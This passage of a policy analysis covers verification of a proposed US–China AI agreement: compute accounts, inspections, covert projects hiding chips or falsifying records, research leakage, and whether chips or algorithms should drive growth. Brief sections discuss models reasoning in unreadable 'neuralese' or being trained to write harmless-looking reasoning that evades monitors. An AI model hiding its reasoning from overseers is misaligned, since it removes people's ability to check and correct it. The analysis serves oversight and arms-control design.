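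The estimate of several months looks too optimistic for a complete system that has to withstand attacks by a major government. Harack and colleagues themselves classify rules on data center computations as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. It therefore seems more sensible to plan for a few years. Inspections and interviews could start much earlier.

Cost may be less of an obstacle than time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, told Rodriguez and Cox that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. If governments spent, for example, $5 billion on verification hardware for 10 million chips, they would have $500 per chip. That could plausibly buy a simple sensor but not a replacement for an H100, which Baker and colleagues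 price at $30,000. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore depends on existing chips remaining usable, which is another reason to prefer separate devices.

### What the 2026 pilots have demonstrated

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* after the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. The paper describes a pilot system Amodo is building for recomputing work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, a technique for checking whether a model's outputs match a recomputation. Amodo has separate projects on power measurements and wiping a chip's memory.

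Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a testbed with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company testing its own security product has a reason to choose easy attacks.

The article shows that engineers are putting the proposed methods onto real hardware, but it was written by the people building the system and gives no detection rates. A convincing demonstration would have to measure how often the system detects deliberate cheating, how often it wrongly flags an honest operator, how much it slows the chips and how much information it leaks. It would also have to show that the results hold at sites far larger than a few racks.

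False alarms could be a serious problem if inspectors make many checks. If they made 1,000 checks a month and 1 percent wrongly indicated cheating, they would have ten false alarms to investigate. Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never produces a false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors should first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and demand a temporary shutdown only if doubt remains. Each step would reveal more of the operator's work, so a system with many false alarms would gradually lose its confidentiality.

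### A compute account

A compute account compares the work that the chips could have done with the work that the operator can explain. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. They run at 40 percent utilization, which is the share of their top speed that goes into useful work. In 30 days, they perform:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 2.59×10⁶ seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

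If the operator's records explain 95 percent of this computation, the other 5 percent is about 5×10²⁴ operations, some or all of which may have gone to undeclared work. That is more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, and five times the draft treaty's ceiling for new models. Crashed jobs and sensor errors may explain the gap. But 5 percent of this site is 5,000 chips, and Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI as work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

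Utilization is the hardest part to check. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their top speed, but the share of that speed that goes to useful work depends on the code. If an operator declares 40 percent and the true figure is 42 percent, the declaration leaves out 5×10²⁴ operations. Baker and colleagues therefore propose using sensors to look for signs of hidden work, such as declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow or use more power than they should.

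An operator might also fill the gap with false records. Recomputation is the main defense against this. Suppose the records consist of 10,000 equal stretches of work, 5 percent of them are false, and a false stretch always fails when rerun. If inspectors choose 60 at random, their chance of including at least one false stretch is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Rerunning those 60 stretches would take about 6×10²³ operations, or 18 days on 1,000 trusted chips of the same kind. If only 1 percent of the records were false, inspectors would need about 300 samples for the same confidence. Rerunning can't detect work that is missing from the records, so inspectors also need an independent estimate of the total computation.

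Small gaps also add up. An unexplained 5 percent every month comes to about 6×10²⁵ operations over a year. To keep the gap below 10²⁴ operations a month, inspectors would have to account for slightly more than 99 percent of the work. The acceptable gap shrinks as algorithms improve. If methods became three times as efficient over a year, inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained share from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent to keep the same limit on what a hidden run could achieve.

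For these reasons, Baker and colleagues think separate devices best suit the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of hidden compute is less dangerous. Features on the chip might eventually allow more precise accounts, if engineers can make them secure. Harack and colleagues point out that a finite supply of chips also helps. The more of the known supply inspectors can account for, the less is available for prohibited work, though this calculation fails if a government is making chips in secret.

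### What openness changes

Public code and logs would remove much of the need for confidential checks on research. If all research were public, inspectors could read about the training method a company had declared instead of using a sealed procedure to identify it.

But a complete record of 95 percent of the work does not show what the other 5 percent was. Public logs are useful as evidence of compliance only if compute accounts show that the logs are nearly complete. Openness could make those accounts more accurate. If engineers elsewhere could read the code and run it on the same type of chip, they might notice that a job declared at 40 percent utilization should have reached 42 percent. If the code is secret, the operator can blame slow work on unusual methods, and inspectors would find that excuse harder to reject.

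Even if AI research were open, verification would still need methods that protect confidential information. To rerun part of a training run, inspectors need the weights from the point where that part began. Plan A keeps those weights secret, so inspectors would have to do the rerun on the research campus or in a neutral data center. Inference data centers also hold customers' requests, so checks there would need to reveal as little as possible.

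The transparency options therefore need different checks, even where the limits on training are the same.

| Option | Main checks | What the checks must protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Public review of code and logs, with compute accounts to show that the logs are complete | Weights, some data and customers' requests | Work that never enters the logs |
| Filtered transparency | Auditors read code on the site and check the compute accounts | Those secrets, plus research methods | Auditors remember what they read, and few people can check their judgment |
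| Algorithmic security | Auditors do the same work but stay on the site; outsiders could use sealed records and short verdicts | Nearly everything about the research | Outsiders can't examine the reasons for a verdict |
| Halt, with large clusters off | Chip counts, seals and power meters | Little beyond the sites' locations and security | Undeclared chips |
| Halt that allows existing models to run | The same counts, plus proof that the chips run only permitted work | Weights and customers' requests | Training that looks like permitted work |

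Filtered transparency can rely more on people and less on new technology. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. An auditor who can read the code, talk to the engineers and watch a job run doesn't need to infer everything from electrical signals. Governments might accept the leaks from this access at the start of an agreement and switch to automated checks later.

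Automated checks that report only a pass or fail would be most valuable under algorithmic security, because governments can't question their auditors who are inside the sealed site. But these checks are among the least mature verification methods.

A strict halt needs the least intrusive checks. If the chips are off, inspectors can seal the machines and measure the electricity supply without seeing any code. If someone secretly turned on 5,000 of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, the extra 7 megawatts would be obvious at an idle site but would be only 5 percent of normal use at a busy one. This advantage disappears if the halt lets companies keep serving customers.

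Limits on particular algorithms need the most intrusive checks. Under a ban on continual learning, like the one in Plan A's scenario, a permitted run and a forbidden one might use the same number of chips, draw similar power and differ by only a small amount of code, so inspectors would have to examine the code, either directly or with an automated test inside a trusted data center.

An automated test also needs an exact definition of the forbidden method. A narrow definition may let a slightly different version pass, and a broad one may forbid harmless research. Experts reading public code would be more likely to recognize a new version of the same idea.

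## How much would openness help a covert AI project?

Even perfect checks on declared chips would miss a secret site, and its staff could still read published research. How much that research would help them depends on how many chips they had hidden and how much of the progress of declared projects they could reuse. The AI Futures Project has published guesses about both, and concludes that bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects.

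### How many chips could a government hide?

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before an agreement. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that the effort could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes the American government carries out the plan's policies competently.

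The scenario puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, which would make the range 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. A reader of the supplement gave the median as 1.5 million, and an author replied that this was before accounting for detection. The scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project uses about 500,000. Roughly half of the world's stock would go to research, so declared researchers would have 200 times as much compute as that project, or about 67 times as much if the project had 1.5 million H100e.

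Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could require owners to declare. The other 1 percent would be 2 million H100 equivalents in 2029, but it would include university clusters and small companies' servers all over the world, so no covert project could collect more than a fraction of it.

Hiding even 500,000 H100e would be hard. A single site with that many H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, and satellites would easily spot it. A government could spread the chips across 100 sites drawing 7 megawatts each. But every site would need builders and operators who might talk, and slow connections between sites would make large training runs harder. Newer chips do more work per watt, so by 2029 the project would probably need less power.

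Smuggling into China is a real case for comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100e of compute had been smuggled past American export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was roughly 3 percent of the world's stock of compute and a third of China's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much compute has been diverted to China. One starts from alleged diversions of chips out of legitimate supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of that, and most of the allegations remain unproven in court. The other estimate uses press reports on the resale market inside China, where journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers. The largest uncertainty is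 how much diversion has gone undetected. Epoch AI's median guess is that a quarter of all diversion has been detected, but its range runs from 10 to 80 percent.

Smugglers may therefore have already moved more compute than the covert project in the scenario has. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is above 200,000 H100e, the low end of Plan A's range. But the smugglers had an easier job because they only had to get past export controls. Selling the chips is legal inside China, and buyers could use them in ordinary commercial data centers. Under an agreement, China would have to declare those data centers, and a covert project would have to hide its chips from American intelligence for years. The world's stock is also growing so fast that 660,000 H100e would be only a third of 1 percent of it in 2029. Still, the smuggling figures make the low end of Plan A's range look optimistic.

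### Which kinds of progress would leak?

Plan A estimates that 67 percent of AI research progress would leak to a covert project under total research transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. The highest estimate is below 100 percent because some progress is hard to copy even when all the research is public.

A covert project could easily copy a new model architecture or a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), since either might take only a few pages to explain. A huge library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning is much harder to move or rebuild, and Plan A would keep some datasets secret. Efficiency gains from designing software and hardware together are little use to a project with different hardware. Other methods help only in training runs too large for a covert project.

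The 67 percent figure therefore depends on where future progress comes from. Openness will give away less than that if progress comes mostly from better data, and more if it comes mostly from new architectures.

The authors would like security experts to replace these rough figures with more detailed forecasts, including how long leaks would take. The delay could matter as much as the percentage leaked. If everything leaked after one year and efficiency tripled annually, covert researchers would always be 3 times less efficient than declared ones. If a third of all progress never leaked, they would be about 38 times less efficient after ten years.

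The estimates are also the same for all covert projects. Under filtered transparency, a Chinese state project might learn much more than 47 percent from returning auditors and researchers, and a private group with some spare chips might learn much less. Publication would help the private group more, because the state project would already have people with inside access.

### A worked comparison

The leak estimates don't show how much more a covert project could do with its chips. To work that out, suppose that the leaked share applies to progress on a logarithmic scale. A 100-fold gain in efficiency is two successive tenfold gains, so a project that learned half of it would become 10 times as efficient. In general, if declared researchers improve efficiency by a factor of E and a share f leaks:

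covert efficiency gain = E^f

With total research transparency and a 100-fold gain, this is 100^0.67, or about 22. The declared side's lead in effective compute is its advantage in chips multiplied by its advantage in methods:

200 × (100 ÷ 22) ≈ 900

The table gives the results for all three options, assuming that the covert project has 500,000 H100e and makes no discoveries of its own.

| Option | Share that leaks | Covert gain if declared efficiency rises 3-fold | Covert gain if it rises 100-fold | Declared lead in effective compute after the 100-fold rise |
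|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 2.1 times | 22 times | 900 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1.7 times | 9 times | 2,300 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.2 times | 2 times | 10,500 times |

At the historical rate of about 3-fold a year, a 100-fold gain would take a little over four years. If AI systems sped up research enough to raise the rate to 10-fold a year, it would take two years.

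The choice of transparency regime matters far more when there is a lot of progress to leak. After a 3-fold gain, a covert project would be less than twice as efficient under total research transparency as under algorithmic security. After a 100-fold gain, it would be more than 11 times as efficient. Under a halt, large-scale research would stop producing new methods, so there would be little to leak.

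A larger covert project would reduce the lead under every option. With 1.5 million H100e, it would be about 300 times behind under total research transparency, 770 under filtered transparency and 3,500 under algorithmic security.

### How capable could the covert project become?

In this example, the covert project falls further behind even when all the research is public. It starts with 1/200 of the declared researchers' compute and ends with 1/900 of their effective compute, because a third of their progress never reaches it.

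But the covert project also becomes more capable in absolute terms, and a model doesn't have to be the best to be dangerous. Under total research transparency, the project's 500,000 H100e would do work that would have taken about 11 million with the methods available at the start. The equivalent figure is 4.4 million under filtered transparency and just under 1 million under algorithmic security.

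Covert projects would also start with a lot of computing power. At 40 percent utilization, 500,000 H100e could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 28 hours. In a month they could do about 5×10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in the American state laws. Scattered sites would be slower, but a patient government could run them for longer.

The declared side's lead in effective compute might also be less useful than it looks. Declared companies would have to obey Plan A's capability ceiling, whereas a covert project could ignore it, so the declared companies might not have the most capable models when the cheating was discovered. Their lead would help them respond after that, if the two governments let them use it.

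One measure of the absolute risk is how long the covert project would take to reach the effective compute that declared researchers had at the start, a 200-fold gain. If declared efficiency triples every year and the project adds no chips, this takes about 7 years under total research transparency, 10 under filtered transparency and 34 under algorithmic security. That starting level is already dangerous because, in the scenario, the agreement takes full effect about a year before companies in an unrestricted race would have built superintelligence.

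The best argument for secrecy in these estimates is that algorithmic security would delay a covert project by 27 more years than total research transparency would. But slower algorithmic progress would also delay it. If declared efficiency rose by only 30 percent a year, the covert project would need about 30 years to reach the same point, even if all the research were public. That is why Plan A combines publication with limits on algorithmic progress.

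### How much could it discover by itself?

The comparison so far assumes that a covert project only copies. Its own research would probably be slow if research speed depends heavily on compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for a 200-fold cut, the covert project would need about 60 years to match one year of declared researchers' progress, or between 18 and 120 years across that range.

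That extrapolates a long way from a guess about a tenfold cut. The group says most of its uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

A reader of the scenario calculated that its covert project would reach superintelligence around 2044, more than ten years after the agreement began. The reader asked why the project would need so long to do what amounted to one year's work, especially when it could read almost everyone else's research. An author answered that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the outcome also depends on how many algorithms leak.

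Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give some support for the idea that compute drives progress. They model how spending on compute also produces better algorithms, and apply the model to METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Both the time horizon and training compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model's assumptions, growth in the time horizon must then be proportional to growth in compute. They also present some experimental evidence, which they describe as limited.

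If they are right, a project with little compute would make slow progress by itself and have to rely on other people's research, so openness would help it more. But their model rules out a runaway process in which software keeps improving itself without more compute, so it can't show whether a covert project could start one. It is also hard to separate the effects of compute and algorithms in a period when both were improving steadily.

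*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, it estimates the total operations used in the published experiments and the speed of the hardware. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with just eight H100s.

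The Transformer was one of the innovations that needed little computation. Its inventors used a single machine with eight older chips, and the experiments in their paper took about 4×10¹⁹ operations. A rack of modern chips could repeat them in hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way to split training across many chips, used as much computing power as 50 H100s.

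Barnett's estimates leave out much of the compute used in research. Published papers rarely include all the failed experiments, and testing a method at full scale may take far more compute than discovering it. He also couldn't include secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or methods for the later stages of training. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and might look for ideas that require less of it.

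Experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and use hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Most universities would find that difficult, but a covert project with 500,000 H100e would have 500 times the necessary hardware and could do 10²⁴ operations in less than an hour and a half.

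So a large covert project could run almost any single experiment on Barnett's list, but declared researchers could test 200 ideas for every one it tested at the same scale, and nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Under total research transparency, the covert researchers could read about the declared side's failures as well as its successes. The failures could be nearly as useful, because the covert researchers could avoid the same dead ends.

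Some of the methods that covert researchers read about might work poorly on their smaller cluster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the Transformer and some other innovations save more compute as training runs get larger. Suppose methods that gave a 100-fold gain on the declared clusters gave only a 30-fold gain at the covert project's scale. With 67 percent leaking, the project would gain about 10-fold rather than 22-fold.

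The AI Futures Project wants research into how to encourage companies to develop methods that work only at large scale, since these would help declared projects without helping covert ones. It might be difficult to find methods that don't help a covert project with hundreds of thousands of chips. For example, a method that needs 1,000 chips would be out of reach for most small groups but well within a government's means.

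### How quickly do competitors copy today?

AI companies already keep some of their work secret, but their competitors still learn a good deal about it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information about how it worked. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies released similar models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative 4×10²⁵ for o1.

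Such cases suggest that the knowledge that something is possible can be a large part of what leaks. Competitors put more effort into an approach once they have seen it work. Under algorithmic security, the public could still use every new model, so a covert team would learn which abilities were achievable and perhaps guess at the methods. The 14 percent estimate might therefore be too low over several years, even if no researcher left the sealed site.

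But copying has limits. A competitor who learns a method on the day of a model's release may still need three months to train a model with it. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy. Companies with a lot of compute also copy ideas from smaller ones. Epoch AI's analyst doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, let alone the 200-fold disadvantage of the scenario's covert project.

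A developer can also catch up without knowing how a stronger model works, by collecting that model's answers and training its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

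How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Distilled models did very well on some mathematics tests, but developers may have tuned them to those tests. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to the original's 79.8 percent, while a version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI's analyst thinks the saving across a wide range of tasks is probably several-fold but less than tenfold.

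If distillation made the covert project 5 times as efficient, the leads in the worked comparison would fall to about 180, 460 and 2,100 times. Research secrecy would not prevent this, since all three options let the public use frontier models. A capability ceiling would help somewhat, because distillation mostly transfers what the stronger model can already do. A covert project would still need its own training and experiments to go beyond the ceiling.

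Open models show the combined effect of these routes. According to Epoch AI, they have stayed about as far behind the best closed models even though the gap in training compute has grown. But the developers of open models have also been adding chips. A covert project that could no longer obtain chips would find it harder to keep up, and its existing chips would gradually fail.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Slowing declared projects should likewise slow a covert one, because most of what it could copy would come from them.

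### What if it made a breakthrough?

A covert project could also discover something nobody else knew. The reader who warned that a very efficient algorithm could run on modest hardware quoted a forecast that, after such a discovery, tens of thousands of groups could train superintelligence from scratch. If that is right, a 200-fold advantage in chips would offer little protection.

Another reader made a similar point about the human brain, which he estimated needs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of one H100. A project with 1.5 million H100e could therefore run more than a million systems of that size if it knew how the brain learns so efficiently. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. The brain's efficiency still suggests that today's methods are far from the limit, though knowing that a better method exists is not enough to find it.

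Other participants considered such a discovery unlikely. One said that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute. That is less reassuring given Barnett's list, which includes the Transformer. The Transformer saved more compute at larger scales but took only eight chips to invent. Researchers may discover a method without a large cluster even if it needs one to show its full value, and the covert project in the scenario would have one.

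In the worked comparison, the covert project would need another 900-fold gain to match the declared researchers, even after 100-fold public progress under total research transparency. The Transformer was a 7.2-fold gain, so the project would have to make between three and four private discoveries of that size. That seems very unlikely for a group with 200 times less compute.

Openness would make it much easier for the covert project to reach the declared researchers' starting level. With everything it had learned from public research, the project would need only another 9-fold gain, not much more than the Transformer provided, compared with 23-fold under filtered transparency and 105-fold under algorithmic security. Openness would therefore make a single lucky discovery more dangerous, even if the discovery owed nothing to published research.

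A halt wouldn't remove this risk either. Kokotajlo worries that even if the world dismantled its chip industry, a hidden project with 100,000 chips could improve its algorithms 10 to 100 times over a decade. The project would have almost nothing to copy, but nobody else would have stronger models to respond with.

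## Should capabilities grow through more chips or better algorithms?

An agreement that allows some AI progress has to specify where the progress comes from. Declared companies could increase their effective compute 100-fold by running 100 times as many chips, using the same chips 100 times as efficiently, or a mix of the two. The resulting models might be equally capable, but a covert project could copy only the better methods, not the chips.

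Plan A relies on chip-led growth, in which most progress comes from added compute, and tries to keep algorithms nearly unchanged. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought leans toward starting with software-led growth, in which governments would freeze the stock of chips and let algorithms improve slowly.

### How chip-led growth would work

Under Plan A, companies would train larger models on more chips, while the two governments limited the pace of algorithmic progress and banned methods they considered too dangerous. Davidson's critique for Forethought, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, quotes the plan's figures for the chip stock, which would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then 1.3-fold to 2-fold a year until 2040. That is roughly a 100-fold increase by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

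Openness helps a covert project much less when capability gains come from more chips rather than better algorithms. If a 100-fold gain came entirely from chips, publication would give a covert project nothing new, and the declared side's 200-fold lead would grow to 20,000-fold. If the gain came entirely from published algorithms, the lead would be about 900-fold under the leak estimates used earlier. With a tenfold gain from each source, it would be about 4,300-fold.

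Cheaper training also changes who can build a given model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes an "access effect", in which more groups can reach a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in which each group can reach a higher level than before. Published algorithms produce both effects for anyone with chips, while adding chips at declared sites improves only what those sites can do. But according to the paper, cheaper hardware also causes both effects, so the gains from more chips stay at declared sites only if governments control who gets the new chips.

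That control would have to become stricter as the stock grew. If the scenario's initial 200 million H100e grew 100-fold, to 20 billion, losing one chip in 10,000 would give covert projects 2 million H100e, four times as many as the scenario's Chinese project has. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they would have very little margin for error.

More chips also mean more copies of each model. A critic commenting on Mowshowitz's roundup of reactions argued that people would lose control of millions of expert-level AIs regardless of the regulations. A defender of the plan replied that all legal research would be regulated and public, and estimated around a 10 percent chance that a covert project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040. This reply addresses who might build something more powerful, but not the worry that the permitted AIs might already be too numerous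 to control.

### Large models with readable reasoning

Another argument for growth through more chips is oversight. Today's models reason in ordinary text, which monitors can read. Researchers could instead develop algorithms that let a model pass its internal numbers directly from one step of reasoning to the next. This is called "neuralese" because nobody can read it.

Neuralese is attractive because it can carry more information per step than text. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a list of 10,000 internal numbers at 16 bits each could hold 160,000. Much of that would be redundant, but a model that didn't have to put its reasoning into words might still need far fewer steps. A small model using neuralese might then match a much larger one that reasons in text. Companies with plenty of chips could instead run the larger model, whose reasoning is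 easier to read.

In the Forethought essay, Davidson concedes to Plan A that scaling through compute is probably safer than scaling through software, largely for this reason, and calls the advantage "a big deal".

More chips alone don't keep reasoning readable, though. A larger model may be able to do more of its thinking without writing it down, which is why METR tested models with their written reasoning turned off. Training can also teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. Abundant compute makes a rule against neuralese easier to obey, but governments would still need the rule and some way to check that the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers.

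Davidson also thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, because otherwise a powerful banned method would remain available to anyone willing to break the rules. Under Plan A, very capable AIs with readable reasoning would do that research, while under his alternative people would do it with help from less capable ones. Plan A's more capable AIs are an advantage, but its world would also have far more chips, which could make a failure of the agreement more dangerous.

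### Does publication remove the reward for new algorithms?

Plan A predicts that publication will slow algorithmic progress as well as reveal it. Better algorithms are the main advantage AI companies have over each other, so a company that must share its discoveries immediately has less reason to fund the research behind them.

One example is neuralese, model reasoning that humans can't read. Many AI researchers think it would be a shame to lose readable reasoning, but each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a competitor gets there first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was making a serious attempt. It would also know that its own success would help its competitors as much as itself, while making its models harder to monitor. Under filtered transparency, success would again give a company an advantage over its competitors. A company that had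 already invested in neuralese would even have a reason to persuade regulators that it was less dangerous than it sounded.

The argument is weaker if the inventor gets a head start. Suppose a method costs $3 billion to develop and would earn $10 billion over two years if one company had it to itself. With a three-month head start, the company would earn about $1.25 billion and lose money on the research. It would need a head start of more than seven months to make a profit. But if the method cost only $100 million to develop, one month would be enough.

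Publication should therefore discourage expensive research much more than cheap research, and a lot of important research is cheap. About half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed very little compute. Companies would still have to pay their researchers, but the revenue from a short lead could easily cover their salaries.

How long a developer kept its lead from a new method would depend on how early competitors noticed the work. With public logs, they could follow an experiment before anyone knew whether it would succeed. But they would still have to recognize its importance and train a model with the method, which might take months.

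A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan overstated the disincentive because it neglected this first-mover advantage. Another reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had conceded something similar in an interview on their podcast. The interviewer had suggested that freedom to publish might motivate researchers more than secrecy does, as it did when DeepMind and the early OpenAI used it to attract staff. Dean found this compelling, and said that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" had to come from regulation.

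Companies might also shift their spending to things that competitors can't copy. In the same discussion, one reader predicted that compulsory publication would either sharply reduce investment or push it into research useful only with a company's private data or hardware. Plan A leaves room for this because it keeps some datasets secret. Such a shift would help contain covert projects, since a huge private dataset is harder to steal than a short description of a method. But it would make oversight harder, because outsiders would see less of what made one model better than another. Engineering skill would also be hard to copy, since competitors could read the code for a training run and still lack the people who know how to keep 100,000 chips working together.

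Companies would still have some incentive to develop better methods even if everyone got them at the same time. A company that spends $50 billion a year on compute would save $10 billion a year if a shared method cut those costs by a fifth. Competition might force it to pass most of the saving on to customers, but it could also use the freed chips to serve more of them. Limits on compute would strengthen this incentive, because getting more out of existing chips is more valuable when a company can't just buy more. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, countries in the scenario cap their growth by trading permits for compute.

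Sharing could also speed up research, because published results let others build on a discovery and save them from repeating failed experiments. A critic in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most advances in AI came from researchers giving their ideas away, and cited the Transformer. If companies halved their spending on algorithms but each dollar produced twice as much progress, progress would continue at the same speed.

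#### Useful research could lose funding too

One of Plan A's authors answered the worry about investment by calling the disincentive "a feature, not a bug". The author expected some algorithmic progress to continue and thought this was fine, partly because it is probably impossible to solve alignment without producing some as a side effect.

But making dangerous research less profitable could also discourage safety research. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research, and it also made chatbots much more useful. A company might not pay for the next such technique if competitors could adopt it immediately. Plan A would give companies another motive, because they would need good safety cases to train more capable models, but each company would still prefer that a competitor paid for a safety method they could all use. Governments could fund this research,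 and public access to the research chips would let more outsiders contribute. Without government funding, publication could slow the safety work that the agreement is meant to allow time for.

Publication would probably weaken the race for expensive algorithmic breakthroughs, but it can't be relied on to stop algorithms from improving. Developers would still get a head start from their own discoveries and benefit from greater efficiency, and shared results would help them make further advances. Nobody has measured the net effect.

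### Freezing chips and letting algorithms advance

Davidson's proposal in the Forethought essay is to ban the building of more compute and new chip factories, then raise capabilities slowly through software. His main reason is that chips added during an agreement could make a race much faster if the agreement collapsed. He also gives an argument about keeping options open:

1. Nobody yet knows which strategy is safer. That depends on whether governments can detect cheating and destroy data centers quickly, and whether they can eliminate covert projects.
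2. If governments start with software and it proves unsafe, they can allow more chips, although these would take time to build.
3. If they start with chips and that proves unsafe, they would have to destroy data centers and factories that people had come to depend on, and there would be enormous resistance.
4. Governments should therefore start with software.

The third step is convincing. Companies and customers would fight much harder to keep a working data center than to get permission to build one. But the argument doesn't account for how hard it is to reverse software progress. If algorithms became 30 percent more efficient each year, they would be 3.7 times as efficient after five years. Governments that then switched to chip-led growth would be adding chips when every chip, including hidden ones, could already do more.

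A government can destroy chips, though doing so is politically hard, but nobody can destroy an algorithm that people have memorized. Plan A therefore favors chip-led growth in a deal that commits each side to destroying the other's new chips if the deal fails. If that commitment isn't credible, Davidson's argument becomes much stronger. Plan A doesn't fully avoid the software problem either, since companies would publish methods that governments then banned, and a cheat could use those methods immediately.

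#### Can a covert project be kept from using the software?

Davidson acknowledges that software progress is likely to leak and suggests three partial remedies.

Better information security is the most direct measure, and it rules out total research transparency. Declared companies could share their methods with each other and with auditors, but they would have to show the public much less.

Another option is to favor algorithms that work well only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a near example. Until 2022, developers used a flawed rule, known as Kaplan scaling, for dividing training compute between model size and data. The corrected rule, Chinchilla scaling, may not have made much difference until training runs became huge, and finding the error took a series of very expensive runs. But once the rule was public, anyone could apply it quickly without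 repeating those runs. A covert project with hundreds of thousands of H100e would also be large enough to benefit.

The last remedy is to design the software and hardware of legitimate projects together, so that the best software runs very inefficiently on other hardware. This would be difficult under a freeze, because a covert project would have diverted its chips from the same supply that the declared sites use. It might work better as old chips wore out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most AI chips break after about five years. If so, keeping 200 million H100e in service would mean replacing about 40 million each year, and governments could require the replacements to use a new design supplied only to declared sites. A large chip industry would then keep running during the freeze, and inspectors would have to make sure that new chips only replaced old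 ones and didn't increase the total.

#### Would progress stay slow?

Freezing the number of chips might not keep software progress slow. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concludes that AI systems able to fully automate AI research might create dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power. A fixed stock of chips would limit how many experiments the AI systems could run at once, and each new model would still take time to train. But the paper's estimates suggest that the research effort needed for further improvements grows more slowly than the software improves, so each advance could make the next one come sooner.

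The model that Whitfill and colleagues use rules out such a runaway process and ties progress to growth in compute. Taken literally, it implies that progress would stop if compute stopped growing, but they studied 2019 to 2025, when conditions were far from a complete freeze.

If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a freeze might stop more progress than Davidson wants. If the other paper is right, governments would have to restrict automated research as well as chips. Under a sensible version of his plan, governments would therefore start with tight limits on research and relax them only after seeing how fast software improved.

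Davidson leans toward starting with software, but he isn't sure which strategy is safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. He says the safety advantages of compute could well outweigh the drawbacks he describes.

### Can regulators slow software?

Inspectors can count chips and factories, but to nearly halt algorithmic progress, regulators would have to judge a constant stream of changes to code, data and training settings. Many of these changes would seem too small to be worth banning, yet fifty that each improved efficiency by 2 percent would together multiply it by 2.7, close to the historical gain for a whole year.

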